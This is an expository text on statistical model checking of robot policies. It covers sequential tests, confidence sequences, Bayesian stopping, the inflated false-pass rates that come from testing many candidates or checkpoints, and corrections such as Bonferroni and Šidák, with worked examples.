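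Repeated checking can take a very long time to produce a false result. For a 95% Okamoto interval at p = 0.5, the gap given by the law of the iterated logarithm exceeds the half-width only at about e^40 runs, or 2 × 10^17. A policy may pass by chance sooner, but with an interval this wide the problem is mostly theoretical.

Many tools stop by default once the confidence interval is narrow enough. This is safe with an Okamoto interval, whose width depends only on the number of runs, n. With Wald and Clopper-Pearson intervals, a lucky streak can end the test early, and the Wald version, applied literally, stops after a single run.

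Chow and Robbins proved in the 1960s that the Wald version reaches its stated coverage in the limit as the required precision ε goes to zero, but a tester always works with a fixed ε. Budde and colleagues calculated coverage at a confidence level of 0.9 and ε = 0.05, and found that it falls below 0.9 for some values of p with both the Chow-Robbins and the sequential Clopper-Pearson procedures. They also describe Frey's fix, which uses a stricter error level at every check, chosen to keep overall coverage at the required confidence. Finding that error level becomes very hard somewhere between 100 and 1,000 runs.

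### Wald's sequential test

Abraham Wald devised a test during the Second World War that can stop early and still limit its errors. His sequential probability ratio test (SPRT) compares two values of p, one on each side of the threshold. Legay, Sedwards and Traonouez (2013), in *Scalable Verification of Markov Decision Processes*, state it for temporal-logic specifications with the hypotheses

H₀: p ≥ p₀ and H₁: p ≤ p₁, where p₀ > p₁.

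In the robot example, p₀ = 0.97 and p₁ = 0.93. The values between them form the indifference region, where the operator will accept either verdict.

The tester keeps a running ratio, which is the probability of the results so far if p were 0.93, divided by their probability if p were 0.97. It starts at 1. A success multiplies it by 0.93/0.97, or 0.959, and a failure multiplies it by 0.07/0.03, or 2.33, so it takes about 20 successes to make up for one failure. Let α be the tolerated risk of rejecting a policy at 0.97, and β the tolerated risk of accepting one at 0.93. The tester then

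- rejects the policy when the ratio reaches (1 − β)/α,
- accepts it when the ratio falls to β/(1 − α),
- and otherwise runs it again.

With both risks at 5%, the boundaries are 19 and 1/19. The robot passes after 70 runs with no failures, 92 with one, or 113 with two. It fails the test if four of its first 14 runs fail.

The guarantee holds however long the test runs. Any series of results that ends in acceptance is at most 1/19 as probable at p = 0.93 as at p = 0.97. Summing over all such series shows that a 0.93 policy is at most 1/19 as likely to be accepted as a 0.97 policy, so its probability of acceptance is at most 5.3%. This limit is 0.3 points above 5% because Wald's boundaries are approximations. In an example that Legay and Delahaye take from Younes, with nominal risks of 20% and 10%, the guaranteed limits are only 22.2% and 12.5%, but the rates in 10,000 simulated repetitions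 were 17.5% and 8.2%. A tester who wants a strict 5% limit on false passes can set the lower boundary to 1/20.

The expected length comes from the logarithm of the ratio. At p = 0.97, its average change per run is

0.97 × (−0.0421) + 0.03 × 0.8473 = −0.0154.

The logarithm ends near −ln 19 = −2.944 with probability 0.95 and near +2.944 with probability 0.05, so its average final value is −2.65. Dividing this by the average change per run, −0.0154, gives about 172 runs. The same calculation gives about 132 runs for a policy at 0.93. A fixed-size test with the same two error limits needs 309 runs and allows up to 14 failures.

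These are averages, and although the SPRT ends with probability 1, the number of runs may have no upper limit (*Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses with Confidence Limits*, 2010). The test takes longest when p lies inside the indifference region, with a peak average of about 243 runs near p = 0.953. *SReach* (2014), which describes a model checker that includes the SPRT, calls the test optimal because it minimises the average number of samples. That optimality holds when p equals p₀ or p₁. With both error limits at 0.1%, the peak average rises to about 1,340 runs, more than the 1,080 or so that a fixed-size test needs.

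The test gives no guarantee about its verdict when p lies in the indifference region. *Statistical Model Checking for Hyperproperties* (2019) explicitly assumes that p lies outside the region, but nobody can check this before testing the policy. By Wald's approximation, the robot's test accepts a policy with p = 0.94 about 15% of the time and one with p = 0.95 about 40% of the time. Budde and colleagues call the SPRT sound only if the region is treated as its margin of error.

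An operator who must limit false passes for policies with p below 0.95 should therefore place the whole indifference region above that threshold, for example with p₁ = 0.95 and p₀ = 0.99. The 5% limit then covers every policy that misses the requirement, and the verdict is uncertain only for policies that meet it. A policy with p = 0.99 needs about 110 runs on average, compared with 181 for the fixed-size test that allows four failures. If the operator raises p₀ to 1, Wald's test becomes the zero-failure test, which ends at the first failure and accepts after 59 clean runs.

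When many simulators run in parallel, the first results to arrive are not a fair sample, because a robot that hits a hazard at step 2 finishes long before one that wanders for 200 steps. The tester therefore has to count runs in the order they started.

### Intervals that hold at every sample size

The SPRT returns a verdict on two values chosen in advance. A confidence sequence gives a whole interval for p after every run, with the guarantee

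P(for all n, the n-th interval contains p) ≥ 1 − δ.

*Confidence Horizons* (2026) explains that these intervals differ from ordinary ones because "for all n" is inside the probability statement, so with probability 1 − δ all the intervals contain p. When they all do, so does the one at which the tester stops, whatever the reason for stopping. Conversely, a method that is valid under every stopping rule must be valid under the rule "stop at the first interval that misses p", so with probability 1 − δ no interval ever misses p.

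The simplest method divides the error level among a list of planned checks. The chance of at least one error is no larger than the sum of the separate chances (the union bound). Suppose the tester allots 2.5% to the test that allows no failures, 1.25% to the one that allows one, and so on, halving the level for each further failure allowed. The total never exceeds 5%. The robot passes after 72 runs with no failures, 125 runs with one, or 177 with two. A policy with p = 0.99 passes by the first check 49% of the time and by the third 80%.

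Under this schedule, however, each further failure requires about 52 more runs, so the test never tolerates a failure rate much above 2%. A policy with p = 0.97 will probably never pass, even though it comfortably meets the requirement. Kueffner and colleagues prove more generally that if the checks are evenly spaced and the error level shrinks by a constant factor each time, the widths of the intervals do not converge to zero. They do converge to zero if the i-th check gets a share of the error proportional to 1/i². Spacing the checks further and further apart narrows the intervals faster in the long run, but leaves long gaps in which the tester learns nothing new.

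Stitching fills these gaps. Howard and colleagues divide the runs into periods, each longer than the last by a constant factor, and give each period a share of the error level. Within a period, a single boundary holds at every sample size. The number of periods up to run n grows like ln n, and the price of dividing the error among them grows like the logarithm of that number, which is why ln ln n appears in the result. For yes-or-no outcomes, their simplest formula becomes

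p̂ ± 0.85 · √((ln ln 2n + 0.72 · ln(10.4/δ)) / n).

At 500 runs and δ = 0.05, this formula gives p̂ ± 0.091. The Okamoto interval is p̂ ± 0.061, but it is valid only if the tester had planned exactly 500 runs. Howard and colleagues don't recommend the first formula unless simplicity is vital, and they construct tighter confidence sequences that are at most twice as wide as an ordinary normal interval over five orders of magnitude in sample size.

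Betting gives still better results for yes-or-no data. Imagine a gambler who doubts that p equals some value q. The gambler starts with a capital of 1 and, before each run, names a probability of success u. A success then multiplies the capital by u/q, and a failure multiplies it by (1 − u)/(1 − q). If p really is q, the average factor is

q · (u/q) + (1 − q) · (1 − u)/(1 − q) = 1,

so the game is fair. The capital in such a game is called a test martingale. If the gambler quits on reaching 20, the average final capital still can't exceed 1, so at most one gambler in 20 ever gets there. This is Ville's inequality, and it allows the tester to reject q as soon as the capital reaches 1/δ. The values of q that the tester has not yet rejected form a confidence sequence.

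To show that the robot's p exceeds 0.95, the gambler bets against q = 0.95 with u = 0.99 every time. Each success multiplies the capital by 1.042, and each failure divides it by five. The capital reaches 20 after 73 successes in a row. If p is below 0.95, the game is worse than fair for the gambler, so the same 5% limit applies. The table shows how many runs the robot needs under each method.

| Failures | One test, chosen in advance | Planned checks, error level halved each time | Betting with u = 0.99, checked after every run |
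|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 72 | 73 |
| 1 | 93 | 125 | 113 |
| 2 | 124 | 177 | 153 |
| 3 | 153 | 228 | 193 |

The bet is the reciprocal of Wald's ratio for 0.95 and 0.99, without the boundary for rejection. A milder form of Wald's indifference region remains. At u = 0.99, the gambler loses money in the long run on any policy with p below about 0.975, so a policy with p = 0.96 will seldom pass.

The gambler can also change u from run to run, provided each choice comes before the result. A poor choice slows the test but doesn't make it less reliable. Kueffner and colleagues learn u from the earlier runs. One version starts by treating all values of p as equally likely and sets u to (successes + 1)/(runs + 2). It has no fixed blind spot above 0.95, but it starts from u = 0.5 and needs 158 clean runs to establish that p exceeds 0.95.

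Other stopping algorithms have proven guarantees when the aim is relative precision, such as an estimate within 10% of the true average. *On Optimizing Simulation-Based Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems via Statistical Model Checking* (Picchiami, 2024) compared two of them on a model of the Apollo lunar module's autopilot. The faster one needed up to 69% fewer simulations, but which one was faster could depend on the random sequence of scenarios, so nobody could reliably pick it beforehand.

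### Sampling an unknown decision process

Kueffner and colleagues developed their methods for a harder task than testing one policy. They want the highest probability with which any policy can reach the goal, in an MDP whose transition probabilities are unknown. The usual approach repeats a loop:

1. Sample: run the process and count how often each action leads to each next state.
2. Infer: compute a confidence interval for every transition probability.
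3. Solve: calculate the lowest and highest values of the best attainable probability that fit these intervals.

If the two values are still too far apart, the loop repeats with more data. According to Kueffner and colleagues, most earlier versions use the full error level in every round, which is the same mistake the tester makes by repeatedly extending the robot's test. They say that the correctness proofs in six earlier papers fail for this reason, including those by Suilen and colleagues (2022) on robust anytime learning and by Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi (2024) on learning policies for LTL objectives. The one exception they know of, by Ashok, Křetínský and Weininger (2019), halves the error level each round, but its published code failed to do this because of a bug.

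The published results may still be correct even though the proof is flawed. Kueffner and colleagues found no case where the existing programs fail reliably, because those programs use the very wide Hoeffding intervals. Their counterexample for such intervals depends on the required width happening to equal p. In the tiny MDP, the sampler neglects the second step, so the computed interval for success runs from 0 to the upper limit for p. The loop then stops exactly when this upper limit falls below p, so the answer is always wrong.

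Their own method divides the error level among all state-action pairs and runs a separate confidence sequence for each. With 1,000 pairs and a total of 5%, each pair gets 0.005%. Every new observation tightens the bounds, so the program can alternate between solving and sampling and concentrate its runs where they matter most. The best variant, ValueTest, directly bounds the average value of the next state instead of the individual transition probabilities. The method needs to know which transitions are possible and to recognise the state at every step, neither of which is needed to test one fixed policy.

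The study compared 20 methods on a set of benchmark MDPs, averaging results over ten repetitions. Each method's score was the number of times more samples it needed than the best method on the same model. ValueTest scored 1.3, and the study's corrected reimplementation of the 2019 method scored 50. The claim that the new approach needs 50 times fewer samples on average comes from that second score. Compared with ValueTest alone, the 2019 method needed about 38 times as many samples.

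Much of that saving comes from changes that don't require confidence sequences. The old loop scored 5.9 once it used Clopper-Pearson intervals, more frequent checks and a slower division of the error level. The remaining gain, from 5.9 to 1.3, is a factor of about 4.5, which is still large when each sample comes from a physical robot.

### Does a Bayesian need to worry about stopping?

A Bayesian tester starts with a prior, a distribution describing how plausible each value of p is before testing. After s successes and f failures, the tester multiplies the prior by p^s(1 − p)^f and rescales the result to get the posterior. This calculation doesn't depend on why testing stopped, so someone who planned 93 runs and someone who kept extending a shorter test draw the same conclusion from the same prior and results.

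The posterior is indeed the same, but the tester can still accept bad policies too often. Suppose the tester starts with a uniform prior, which treats all values of p as equally likely, and accepts the robot once the posterior probability that p ≥ 0.95 reaches 95%. This happens after 58 runs with no failures, 92 with one, or 123 with two. Each count is one lower than for the tester who kept extending the test. A policy with p just below 0.95 therefore passes within 180 runs about 12% of the time.

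Some statistical model checkers use a Bayes factor instead. This is the prior-weighted average probability of the results over all p that meet the requirement, divided by the same average over all p that don't. *SReach* offers such a test and describes Bayes factors as more robust than classical testing. But with a uniform prior, the factor passes 20 after only 14 clean runs, and a policy with p just below 0.95 completes 14 clean runs 49% of the time. The factor is so high because the uniform prior includes many far worse policies, which almost never complete 14 clean runs. *SReach* also offers a version with an indifference region between the two hypotheses.

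Stopping early is safer with a Bayes factor that tests a single value, p = q. With a uniform prior, this Bayes factor equals the capital of the gambler who learns u from a uniform starting point, so Ville's inequality limits its errors whenever testing stops. When the hypothesis covers a range of values, the inequality limits only the error averaged over the prior.

That average is useful if the prior describes the policies that arrive for testing. Suppose an operator believes that 90% of them are good, with p = 0.99, and the rest are bad, with p = 0.9. Eight clean runs then raise the operator's probability that a policy is good to 95%. About 5% of the policies that complete eight clean runs are bad if the operator is right about the proportions, but 81% are bad if only 10% of the arriving policies are good.

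## Why can the first policy that passes be a lucky one?

When a robot's policy fails its test, the operator usually trains and tests another, and repeats this until one passes. Even if each test is sound, with a fixed number of runs and no early stopping, the policy that passes may have done so by luck, because each new test is another opportunity for a lucky pass.

Henriques and colleagues automated this loop to search for a policy whose probability of satisfying a formula exceeds θ. Before each test, their program makes the policy always take its most probable action in each state. The program stops if the policy passes and otherwise starts learning again. Their formula describes an undesirable event, but the same statistics apply to a robot that has to reach a goal.

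They treat a pass as conclusive and rely on restarts to make a missed policy unlikely. If each restart finds a good policy with probability at least c whenever one exists, T restarts all miss it with probability at most (1 − c)^T, and

T = ln η / ln(1 − c)

restarts bring that probability down to η. With c = 0.1 and η = 0.05, the search needs 29 restarts.

The argument holds only if a bad policy never passes, which no statistical test can guarantee. Henriques and colleagues allow for this by claiming correctness only "up to confidence in the results of classical SMC" (statistical model checking). That qualification would be enough for a single test, but the loop repeats the test, and Legay and colleagues object that the repeated tests will eventually give a wrong answer. Each extra restart lowers the chance of missing a good policy but raises the chance of accepting a bad one.

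### How quickly false passes accumulate

If a bad policy passes with probability b, then at least one of M such policies passes with probability

1 − (1 − b)^M,

provided the tests are independent.

Suppose an operator runs each policy 20 times and accepts it if at least 19 runs succeed, since 19/20 is 0.95. A policy with success probability p = 0.85 fails three times as often as the requirement allows. It has no failures with probability 0.85^20 = 3.9% and exactly one with probability 20 × 0.15 × 0.85^19 = 13.7%, so it passes about 18% of the time. If the operator tests ten such policies, the probability that at least one passes is about 85%.

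The test that requires 59 clean runs is much stricter, and a policy with p = 0.94 passes it only 2.6% of the time. But if 50 such policies are tested, the chance of at least one false pass is about 73%. For the 29 restarts in the calculation above, the chance is 53%.

| Policies tested | Chance of a false pass if all have p = 0.90 | If all have p = 0.94 | If all are just below 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
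| 1 | 0.2% | 2.6% | 4.8% |
| 10 | 2% | 23% | 39% |
| 50 | 10% | 73% | 92% |
| 200 | 33% | 99% | over 99.9% |

Testing the same robot repeatedly has the same effect. An operator who gives a robot with a 0.94 success probability fifty separate 59-run tests, and counts any pass, will accept it 73% of the time.

The loop is most misleading when the task is impossible. If no policy can do better than 0.94, good training will produce many policies close to 0.94, which are the hardest to tell from acceptable ones. None of the candidates should pass, so a loop without a limit on restarts can end only in a false pass. With the 59-run test, this takes 38 or 39 candidates on average, and the operator then wrongly concludes that the task is feasible.

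Henriques and colleagues used only five to ten restarts and a strict test, which required a Bayes factor of 1,000. With their prior and the robot's threshold of 0.95, the factor reaches 1,000 after about 74 runs without a failure. A policy just below the threshold completes that many 2.2% of the time. Their program can also stop during learning if the current policy has enough successes. With ten restarts and 30 rounds of learning in each, this allows up to 300 more chances of a false pass.

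Their published results show no sign of a lucky policy passing. In 11 combinations of benchmark and threshold, PRISM's exact calculation showed that no policy exceeded θ. The program ran ten times on each combination, with ten restarts per run, so it tested about 1,100 learned policies. Its reported answer was correct in all 11 cases, even though the best possible policy was only about 0.02 below θ in the closest ones. These results suggest that a short loop with a strict test seldom accepts a policy by luck, although the objection by Legay and colleagues is right about a loop that continues indefinitely.

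### What share of the passing policies is good?

The chance of at least one false pass always grows with M. The chance that a particular passing policy is bad depends instead on the supply of candidates. If a share g of them is good, and good and bad candidates pass with probabilities a and b, the share of passing policies that are good is

g·a / (g·a + (1 − g)·b).

Suppose that 1 in 100 candidates has p = 0.98 and the rest have p = 0.94. Among 10,000 candidates, 100 are good, and about 30 of them pass the 59-run test. About 257 of the 9,900 bad ones also pass. Only about 11% of the passing policies are therefore good, even though each bad policy has at most a 5% chance of passing.

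When the bad candidates are nearly good enough, the search is shorter but its result is less reliable. If they have p = 0.90 instead of 0.94, only about 20 of them pass, and about 61% of the passing policies are good. The operator must then test about 200 candidates on average to get one pass, compared with about 35 at 0.94.

| Share of candidates with p = 0.98 | Good share of passes if the rest have p = 0.94 | If the rest have p = 0.90 |
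|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1% | 13% |
| 1 in 100 | 11% | 61% |
| 1 in 10 | 56% | 94% |
| 1 in 2 | 92% | 99% |

The chance that at least one bad policy passes can be high even when most passing policies are good. If an operator tests 50 candidates, half good (0.98) and half bad (0.94), at least one bad policy passes 48% of the time. That is the relevant risk if the operator plans to deploy every policy that passes. But about seven or eight good policies also pass, so an operator who deploys just one passing policy, picked at random, gets a good one 92% of the time.

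At the same 5% error level, a test that rejects fewer good policies can give a better result. The 181-run test that allows four failures accepts 70% of policies with a success probability of 0.98 and 1.4% of those with 0.94. When 1 candidate in 100 is good, this test raises the share of passing policies that are good from 11% to 33%, so most of them are still bad.

If the candidates come independently from a known supply, a first pass at the third candidate deserves no more trust than a first pass at the three-hundredth. Let A = g·a + (1 − g)·b be the probability that a random candidate passes. The first pass comes at candidate k with probability (1 − A)^(k−1) · A, and it comes at candidate k and is a good policy with probability (1 − A)^(k−1) · g·a. Dividing the second probability by the first gives g·a / A, the same share as before, which doesn't depend on k. Earlier failures don't change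 the probability that the next candidate is good, so shuffling the candidates before testing doesn't help.

In practice the operator rarely knows the mix of good and bad candidates, so a long run of failures gives information about it. Suppose two mixes are equally likely. In one, half of the candidates are good, with p = 0.98, and the rest have p = 0.94. In the other, every candidate has p = 0.94. If the first candidate tested passes, it is good with probability 80%. If the first pass comes only after 30 failures, that probability is about 5%, because so many failures make it likely that there are no good candidates.

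Checkpoints, the copies of a network saved at intervals during one training run, are also not independent. Neighbouring checkpoints are nearly the same policy, so they tend to be good or bad together. If the policy improves steadily, testing the checkpoints from first to last puts the bad ones first, and one of them may pass by luck before a good one is tested.

### Why the best score falls on retesting

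An operator can also test every candidate and keep the one with the highest score, rather than stopping at the first pass. The winner's score is then too high on average. Legay and colleagues point out that with a fixed number of runs per policy, the largest of M estimates tends to 1 as M grows, regardless of the true probabilities. With enough candidates, some imperfect policy will pass all its runs by chance.

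How quickly this happens depends on the length of the test. The table gives the average best score among policies that all have p = 0.85.

| Policies tested | 20 runs each | 500 runs each | 5,000 runs each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85% | 85% | 85% |
| 10 | 96% | 87% | 86% |
| 100 | 99.9% | 89% | 86% |

When an operator runs ten equally mediocre policies 20 times each, the best score is, on average, high enough that the policy appears to meet the robot's requirement. When the operator runs that policy another 20 times, its average score is 85%. The score falls even though the policy has not changed, because the operator chose it partly for its high first score, and the new runs played no part in that choice.

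*Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) calls this maximization bias. In terms of satisfaction probabilities, with p̂ for a policy's observed share of successes, it states that

E[largest p̂] ≥ largest p,

where E is the average over repetitions of the whole comparison. Each p̂ is correct on average when considered alone. But the largest one is at least as large as the p̂ of the truly best policy, and it is larger whenever another policy gets lucky enough to overtake it.

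If the candidates differ in quality, part of the winner's lead is real. Suppose their true probabilities follow a beta distribution with a mean of 0.85 and a standard deviation of 0.04. With 20 runs each, only about 20% of a policy's lead over the average should persist on a retest. A policy with a perfect first score is 15 points ahead and should keep about 3 of them, scoring about 88% on the retest. With 500 runs each, about 86% of the lead should persist.

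The usual remedy is to evaluate the chosen candidate again with new data. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* warns that this tends to underestimate the best performance available, because luck may have led the researcher to choose the wrong candidate. That bias matters when the goal is to measure how well a method could do with ideal settings, but fresh runs still give an unbiased estimate of how often the chosen robot will succeed, which is what an operator wants to know.

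### Checkpoints and random seeds

Researchers using reinforcement learning have good reason to choose among many candidate policies, because a policy can get worse as training continues. Echevarrieta, Arza and colleagues (2026) measured this decline in *Best Policy Tracking in Reinforcement Learning*. They trained policies with a widely used algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization, on seven simulated control tasks, using 30 random seeds per task. They then divided the gap between the best policy so far and the latest one by the gap between the best and the average, counting a latest policy below the average as a complete loss. The median ratio was 0.02 on the easiest task, a lunar lander, and 0.44 on a two-legged walker.

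Common software packages differ in how they choose which policy to return. Stable-Baselines3 returns the last one unless the user adds an evaluation step. Sample Factory and RL Games select a policy by its results in recent training episodes, which earlier versions of the policy partly produced. In experiments by Echevarrieta and colleagues, running a checkpoint on five separate validation episodes at intervals and keeping the best scorer beat each of the other two methods in about 66% of comparisons, as judged by 500 further episodes from different starting states.

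Five episodes were enough to rank the checkpoints because each episode returned a numerical reward and every checkpoint started from the same five states. The order was nearly the same as with 500 episodes, with correlations between 0.84 and 0.98. Yes-or-no results give less information. A policy with p = 0.85 succeeds in all five runs 44% of the time, so about nine of 20 such checkpoints would have a perfect score. Even when the checkpoint with the highest five-episode score is a good one, that score is a biased estimate of its performance.

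Tests on physical robots are often short because they take robot time and human effort. *RACE* (2026), which proposes ranking robot checkpoints without running them, notes that both are substantial when one training run produces many checkpoints to evaluate. Giving each of 20 checkpoints the 59-run test could take up to 1,180 runs, so an operator is tempted to do only 20 runs each, which makes the best score less reliable.

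*WireCraft* (2026), a simulation benchmark for robots that handle cables, selects and scores checkpoints on the same evaluation runs. It keeps the three checkpoints of each policy that most often reached the connector, and describes the reported figures as an optimistic, best-observed estimate. It also reports how often these checkpoints inserted the connector, which was not used for selection. However, both results come from the same runs, so a lucky set of runs can still raise both figures. *Credit Where It Matters* (2026), which trains AI agents to carry out tasks in a computer terminal, instead chooses the checkpoint with the highest success rate on validation tasks and uses separate benchmark tasks only for reporting.

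The choice of checkpoint can change published results. In work on training language models, *Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind* (2026) recalculated the scores of 24 training variants under different rules for choosing a checkpoint. The best checkpoint scored higher than one taken at a fixed point in training, by 1.98 points for the existing methods and 1.71 for the new ones. Some of that gain may be real, since the best-scoring checkpoint can also be a better policy. The main findings held under every rule, but several differences of less than a point reversed.

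Choosing among random seeds has the same effect. In *Let's Play Again*, Clary, Foley and colleagues (2019) trained three algorithms on five Atari games with ten seeds each, then tested every trained policy on 100 games. In some cases, the score distributions were almost the same across all ten seeds. A researcher who tested each policy on only a few games would have seen a best and a worst seed even though the policies hardly differed.

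According to Clary and colleagues, the bias grows with more models, more variable scores and shorter tests. They add that when some models are more variable than others, choosing the highest score favours the variable ones over the good ones. For yes-or-no results, p alone determines the variability of a run, but unequal testing creates a similar problem. A policy with p = 0.85 has a perfect score 3.9% of the time after 20 runs and almost never after 100, so ranking by success rate tends to put the least-tested candidates on top.

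Tuning adds another round of selection, because researchers try different hyperparameters, such as the learning rate, and keep the best. *The Cross-environment Hyperparameter Setting Benchmark for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) used 250 training runs per setting to establish the true values, then measured the bias that arises with fewer runs. With ten seeds or fewer, which it describes as common in the literature, tuning separately for each environment produced a bias several times larger than choosing one setting for all of them. An algorithm with more hyperparameters has more settings to try, so its published results tend to be more optimistic.

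### When luck hardly matters

Testing each policy on many runs keeps the bias small even when there are many candidates. In *Probabilistic Black-Box Checking via Active MDP Learning*, Shijubo, Waga and Suenaga (2023) search for the policy most likely to satisfy a temporal-logic formula in an unknown system. Their program learns a model from the system's inputs and outputs, calculates the best policy for that model, and repeats this as the model improves, so one search produces many policies. They estimate each policy's satisfaction probability from 5,000 runs and report the largest estimate.

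An estimate from 5,000 runs has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/5,000), which is at most about 0.007. If ten policies were equally good, the highest of their scores would on average be only about 0.01 too high. With 20 runs per policy, the standard error could be as large as 0.11.

Shijubo and colleagues repeated each search 20 times and compared the average of the reported maxima with the exact optimum from PRISM. In a small grid world, where a robot had to reach its goal within ten steps, the average was 0.617 and the exact value was 0.618. In a larger grid world, the average was 0.672 and the exact value was 0.671. Across 24 formulas, the average exceeded the exact value only four times, and by no more than about 0.002. Shijubo and colleagues attribute such differences to statistical error.

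The agreement with PRISM is slightly weaker evidence than it appears. PRISM calculated the highest probability that any policy can reach, which may be higher than the p of the policy that the search selected. A policy slightly below the optimum would still match PRISM's figure if its score overestimated its p by the same amount. But with 5,000 runs per policy, that amount would usually have to be about 0.01 or less.

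Suppose the robot's operator accepted any policy that succeeded in at least 95% of 5,000 runs. A policy with p = 0.94 would pass about 0.13% of the time, so testing fifty such policies would produce at least one false pass about 6% of the time, compared with 73% for the 59-run test. Policies at 0.93 would almost never pass. A policy just below 0.95 would still pass about half the time, since this rule leaves no margin for error, but its shortfall would be too small for most operators to care about.

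## How can many policies be searched without losing the guarantee?

If fifty policies all have a success probability of 0.94, the 59-run test has a 73% chance of passing at least one of them. The tester can bring this risk back below 5% either by making every test stricter or by choosing one policy first and then testing it on runs not used to choose it. The examples below use fifty candidates, a threshold θ of 0.95 and an error level δ of 0.05 for the whole search.

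### Dividing the error among the candidates

By the union bound, the total risk of a false pass is at most δ if a tester with M candidates allows each test an error of δ/M. This is the Bonferroni correction. For the zero-failure test this means

θ^n ≤ δ/M, or n ≥ (ln M + ln(1/δ)) / (−ln θ).

With fifty candidates, each test gets an error level of 0.1%, and the number of clean runs required per test rises from 59 to 135. Multiplying the number of candidates by ten adds only about 45 runs to each test.

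The Šidák correction is slightly less strict. If M independent tests each have an error of δ_M, all of them avoid a false pass with probability (1 − δ_M)^M. Setting this equal to 1 − δ gives

δ_M = 1 − (1 − δ)^(1/M).

Legay and colleagues use this version. For fifty candidates, δ_M is 0.1025% instead of Bonferroni's 0.1%, and the test still takes 135 runs. For a thousand candidates, the test takes 193 runs instead of 194.

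The Šidák correction still works if the operator trains each new candidate in response to earlier failures, provided every test uses new runs, because the next test passes a bad policy with probability at most δ_M regardless of earlier results. If all candidates are tested on the same recorded list of slips and passers-by, their results are no longer independent, but the Bonferroni correction remains valid.

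Fifty tests of 135 runs each would take 6,750 runs, but stopping each test at the first failure takes far fewer. A policy with p = 0.94 first fails after about 17 runs on average, so testing fifty such policies takes about 830 runs. The correction also makes good policies fail the test more often. A policy with p = 0.99 completes 135 runs without a failure only 26% of the time, compared with 55% for 59 runs.

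A test that allows some failures rejects good policies less often. If the test allows up to seven failures in 387 runs, a policy below the threshold passes at most 0.1% of the time, and a policy with p = 0.99 fails the test about 4% of the time. The comparable test for a single policy takes 181 runs, so searching fifty candidates roughly doubles the length of the test.

Suppose one of the fifty policies has p = 0.99 and the rest have p = 0.94. The tester takes them in random order, drops any policy at its eighth failure and stops the search at the first pass. A bad policy lasts about 133 runs on average. The search takes about 3,800 runs and finds the good policy about 96% of the time.

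Legay and colleagues apply the same division to Wald's sequential test, replacing both error limits with Šidák values. For fifty candidates and hypotheses of 0.99 and 0.95, a policy with p = 0.99 then needs about 280 runs on average, compared with 110 without the correction. An operator who needs only one good policy can leave the risk of rejecting a good policy at 5%. Rejecting a candidate with p = 0.95 then takes about 72 runs, compared with 166 when both limits are tightened.

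For estimation, they require every estimate to lie within ε of its true value, so that the highest one does too, whichever policy it belongs to. By Okamoto's bound, one estimate from N runs is too high by ε or more with probability at most e^(−2Nε²). All M estimates avoid this with probability at least (1 − e^(−2Nε²))^M. Setting this to 1 − δ, solving for N and adding ln 2 to cover errors in both directions gives

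N = (ln 2 − ln(1 − (1 − δ)^(1/M))) / (2ε²), rounded up.

For ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, testing a single policy takes 18,445 runs. Testing fifty policies takes 37,880 runs per policy, testing a thousand takes 52,856 per policy, and testing a million takes about 87,400 per policy. The number of runs per policy grows with the logarithm of the number of policies, M, but the total is M times the number per policy, which is about 1.9 million runs for fifty policies.

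### When nobody knows how many candidates there will be

Bonferroni and Šidák both require the tester to fix M in advance. If the operator intends to keep training policies until one passes, the tester can give the k-th candidate an error level of

6δ / (π²k²).

The sum of 1/k² over all k is π²/6, so these shares add up to δ even if the search never ends. The first candidate needs 69 clean runs, the tenth 158 and the fiftieth 221. Fifty candidates could take about 9,200 runs in total, compared with 6,750 if the tester had known the number of candidates beforehand.

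*Multi-Objective Statistical Model Checking using Lightweight Strategy Sampling* (D'Argenio, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2026) instead divides the allowed error δ among batches of policies. The i-th batch gets (1 − f)^(i−1) · f · δ, where the user chooses the fraction f, and the policies in a batch share this equally. With f = 0.5 and batches of fifty, each robot in the first batch needs 149 clean runs, and the number per robot rises by 13 or 14 with each further batch.

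| Clean runs needed by | 1st candidate | 50th | 1,000th |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Bonferroni for 50 candidates | 135 | 135 | not covered |
| Šidák for 1,000 candidates | 193 | 193 | 193 |
| Shares of 6δ/(π²k²) | 69 | 221 | 338 |
| Batches of 50, error level halved each time | 149 | 149 | 405 |

Halving the error level after each batch, rather than after each candidate, reduces the number of runs that later candidates need. If the tester halved it after every candidate, the fiftieth would need 735 clean runs. D'Argenio, Hartmanns and colleagues compare several settings for their own estimation problem and find that small batches with f = 0.5 are faster at first, but more cautious settings overtake them in a long search.

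### One final test on fresh runs

The tester can also avoid correcting for the number of candidates. The operator compares the candidates in any way and picks one, and the tester then gives it the ordinary 59-run test on fresh runs. Once the choice is fixed, the new runs are independent of everything that led to it. If the chosen policy is below the threshold, it therefore passes with probability at most 5%, regardless of how many candidates the operator compared.

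The comparison can use training episodes, simulated margins or a developer's hunch, and the operator may look at the results as often as they like. None of this affects the validity of the final test, but it affects the chance of passing. Suppose again that one candidate has p = 0.99 and 49 have p = 0.94. If the operator runs each one 20 times and keeps the best, breaking ties at random, the good policy is selected about 6% of the time, because about 14 of the bad ones also have perfect scores. With 100 runs each, it is selected about 63% of the time.

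Those 100-run comparisons use 5,000 runs in total. When followed by a final test of 181 runs that allows up to four failures, the search accepts the good policy about 61% of the time. The corrected search described above succeeded 96% of the time with about 3,800 runs. A fresh final test needs few runs, but a thorough comparison before it still needs many. The final test therefore saves the most when the developer has already collected the comparison data for other reasons, such as monitoring checkpoints during training.

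If the chosen policy fails, the operator will want to test the runner-up. A second test at the 5% level can raise the total risk of a false pass to nearly 10%, so a tester who used the whole 5% on the first test can't run another without exceeding it. Planning for several final tests in advance avoids this. The tester divides the error level among the final tests, not among all the candidates the operator compared, so the increase in runs is small. Two attempts need 72 clean runs each, and five need 90 each. If the number of attempts isn't fixed, the tester can set the error level of the kth final test to 6δ/(π²k²), which requires 69 clean runs for the first test, 96 for the second and 111 for the third.

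The operator can still use the runs from a failed final test to retrain the policy or to choose the next one. Those runs then count as comparison data, so the next final test needs new runs.

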